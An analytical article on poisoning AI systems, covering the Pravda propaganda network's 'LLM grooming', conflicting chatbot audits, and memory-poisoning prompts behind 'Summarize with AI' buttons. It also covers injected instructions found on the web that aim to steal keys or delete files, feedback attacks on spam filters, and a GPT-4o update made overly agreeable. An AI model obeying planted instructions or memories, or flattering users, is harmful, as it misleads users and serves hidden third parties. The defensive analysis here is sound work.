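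The evidence that the operator is writing for AI systems is weaker and rests largely on how few people read the sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, cites an estimate of 955 visitors a month for one English-language site in the network. An operator who publishes millions of articles for almost no readers may well be writing for AI systems, but may also be trying to influence ordinary search results or be paid by volume. The American Sunlight Project, the non-profit that named the tactic "LLM grooming", wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

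There is better evidence of intent for a different operator, the Social Design Agency. Bloomberg's *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality* is based on 73 leaked files from the agency. The files describe plans for imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks to shape what people and chatbots say about politics. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, assumes the leak is genuine, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*.

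The files are weaker evidence of what the agency achieved. One project was to train AI platforms on about 200,000 German web pages. RBC-Ukraine reports that, according to one document, the pages had been created, while osna.fm describes them as still in preparation. Journalists did find three of the imitation encyclopedias, which the hosting company later suspended. None of this establishes what the Pravda network's operator intends.

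### What chatbots took in

NewsGuard found links to false Pravda stories in 56 of 450 chatbot answers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found the network's content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, and found that Wikipedia contributors had been citing Pravda sites. A developer that blocks the network's domains could therefore still pick up its claims from Wikipedia.

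The links show that chatbots retrieved Pravda pages, but they don't show whether the chatbots had also learned from those pages in training. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, removed the network's domains from their training text. In *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), they say that to their knowledge nobody had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda in this way before. If they are right, other models may have trained on Pravda articles, but this wouldn't show that the articles had any effect.

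### Why two audits disagreed

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33.55% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025) put the figure at 5%.

NewsGuard asked every chatbot about 15 false claims, each in three ways. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt assumed the claim was true, and the "malign" prompt was meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues used 13 neutral questions, five of them taken from NewsGuard. Working from Manchester and Bern, they put each question to four chatbots four times in each city, which gave 416 answers.

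This difference alone could produce a large gap. Suppose chatbots repeat a claim in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 25% of answers to leading ones and 70% of answers to malign ones. An audit that used all three equally would report 33%, and one that used only neutral questions would report 5%. The real gap probably has other causes too. Four of the ten chatbots said yes when NewsGuard asked the neutral question of whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

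The two audits also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim, and they asked each chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no". An answer such as "this reportedly happened, but treat it with care" could therefore count as misinformation in NewsGuard's audit but not in theirs. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as misinformation when they flagged the claim as disinformation, but under NewsGuard's published rules such an answer counts as a debunk.

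The second audit took place on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published the results of the first, so the companies had had time to correct their answers to the questions NewsGuard had made public. Microsoft made a similar correction after NPR's later test, when its search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with it. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that the chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, counting non-answers as failures. The equivalent figure in March was about 52%, although the claims tested may have differed.

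Neither audit shows how many wrong answers came from the Pravda network. In NewsGuard's audit, about 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers in the whole audit linked to one of the network's false stories, so at least 95 repeated a claim without such a link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so they may have used Pravda pages without saying so. In the other audit, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to Pravda. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, and only four of the 34 used the links to support a false claim.

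### Gaps in reliable information

Alyukov and colleagues think most of the Pravda links resulted from data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. None of the three questions about widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced a link to Pravda. All 34 links came from five narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. For three of those questions, Copilot linked to Pravda all eight times. Because repeated runs agreed so closely, the 416 answers provide much less evidence than 416 separate tests would, and adding questions would have been more informative than adding runs.

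The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links across all types of question, which seems too strict a test. On a well-covered subject, the many reliable pages in search results would crowd out planted ones, even those written for AI. Planting and data voids can also work together, because an operator can fill a void deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this, since the network copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject rather than focusing on neglected ones, but copying everything will still fill some voids.

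All the chatbots could search the web, so the audit couldn't separate what they had learned in training from what they had just retrieved. A developer could test whether a model had learned the claims in training by turning off search and asking about ones that had appeared only on Pravda sites before the model's training cutoff.

### Measurements from 2026

In July 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran, and compared them with ordinary search engines. The search engines failed to challenge the claims more often than the chatbots did. NPR counted a search engine as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Avoiding chatbots might therefore not protect a person worried about propaganda. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both chatbots and search engines.

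Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. The report's co-author Miller treats such results in *AI Manipulation* as evidence of a new kind of information warfare. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts the one-in-six figure but objects that it does not show that Russia built the sites for AI systems. The objection is sound, because the models' answers alone can't show what the pages' writers intended.

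Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rate, using subjects deliberately chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers, counting answers that attributed a claim to its source or warned about it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

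| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Neutral, leading and malign; ten chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Neutral; four chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one Russian body; five models | Supporting or amplifying the claim | 17% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Neutral and leading; six chatbots | Anything short of a clear rebuttal | About 25% |
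| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Subjects with little reliable coverage; two models | Repeating the claim in any form | About 70% |

The rates depend so much on the choice of questions and the definition of failure that they can't show a trend. Answers also vary from one run to the next. When the Global Disinformation Index asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the answers ranged from reporting no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

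The same organisation came closest to testing whether planted pages changed the answers. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a real effect. Other sites may also have carried the same claims, which NewsGuard had warned about because the Pravda network copies its material from elsewhere.

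The network may also be publishing less, at least in German. The German broadcaster NDR counted more than 800,000 articles on the German site over three years, or about 730 a day, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. In June 2026 the average was 100 a day. Chatbots cited the network in only two of NDR's 30 queries.

### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

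It is easier to work out who benefits when the poisoned content is advertising. Microsoft (2026) described companies that hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves this to memory, it may favour the company in later, unrelated conversations.

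Microsoft found over 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that used a technique it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". It found them over a 60-day period, according to a summary by the security company Aviatrix.

Here the first two findings are hardly in doubt, since the text is addressed to an assistant and includes the name of the company it is meant to help. But the count only covers attempts, so we don't know how many assistants saved the instruction or recommended a company because of it. To find out, a provider could search stored memories for the wording, then compare the assistant's recommendations with and without the saved instruction.

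The 31 companies may be unconnected. Microsoft notes that free tools for making these prompts are available, so similar wording may come from a shared tool. An investigator could better identify who is behind the prompts by grouping them by beneficiary, and would probably find 31 separate marketing efforts. Even then, a company's web agency may have added the button without the company knowing what the button did.

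Because the link fills in the visitor's own message box, even a log that labels each piece of text with its sender would list the visitor as the sender. A provider needs to record that the text arrived through a link, or it may mistake the victims for attackers.

### Injected instructions on the public web

Google searched the public web for instructions aimed at AI systems. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known patterns of injected text. They then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives.

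The researchers sorted the remaining instructions by apparent purpose, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* gives examples. Some were jokes, such as telling AI systems to "Tweet like a bird", and others offered guidance, such as reminding users to check facts. Some were meant to keep AI agents away from a site, and others to improve a site's position in AI search results. The clearly malicious ones were meant to steal data such as API keys or to delete every file on the user's machine.

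In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google said that most prompt injection authors appeared to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Google thought an instruction to delete files was unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the counts, readers can't tell whether that means thousands of new pages or a few dozen.

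That figure also depends on whether search manipulation for marketing counts as malicious. SecurityWeek lists search manipulation separately from the malicious attacks, while Help Net Security includes it among them. A rise in pushy advertising would therefore count as a rise in malicious attacks only under Help Net Security's reading.

Many results of a search for known patterns will look alike even if unrelated people wrote them, because people copy published examples. To identify an organised group, the investigator has to look for links that copying would not create, such as common ownership or data-stealing instructions that send their results to the same private address. The search will also miss new wording, which a capable attacker is more likely to use.

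### False feedback

Planted feedback differs from planted pages because the provider usually knows which account sent it. Email companies dealt with planted feedback long before chatbot companies did. Gmail trains its spam filter partly on users' reports that a message is spam or legitimate. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes organised attempts in 2017 and 2018 to mislead the filter with false reports. A spammer who uses enough accounts to report spam as legitimate may shift the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail, which Bursztein calls "model skewing".

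In an earlier experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. They could also stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

One defence is to limit how much each person can contribute. Suppose 10,000 honest users each rate five answers, and an attacker's 100 accounts each rate 1,000. The attacker has supplied two-thirds of the 150,000 ratings. If the provider counts at most ten ratings per account, the attacker's share falls to about 2%. The attacker would need 10,000 accounts to regain two-thirds, and the provider could apply a single ten-rating limit to any group of accounts it links together.

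Since 1% was enough to ruin SpamBayes, a 2% share may still be too much. The provider can also require agreement among independent users, for example by showing an answer to three users picked at random and counting their verdict only when all three agree. An attacker with 2% of the users would then control all three about eight times in a million. The selection must be random, because if users choose what to rate, the attacker can send three accounts to the same answer. This defence is harder to apply to chatbots than to bulk email, because each user normally gets a different answer. It also discards accurate feedback from people with unusual needs, such as speakers of a language that few other users know.

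Ordinary users' ratings can shift a language model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI did not blame an organised group. If a group tried to cause such a shift, the provider would need to compare who sent the ratings as well as the ratings themselves, because thousands of honest users may also prefer flattery.
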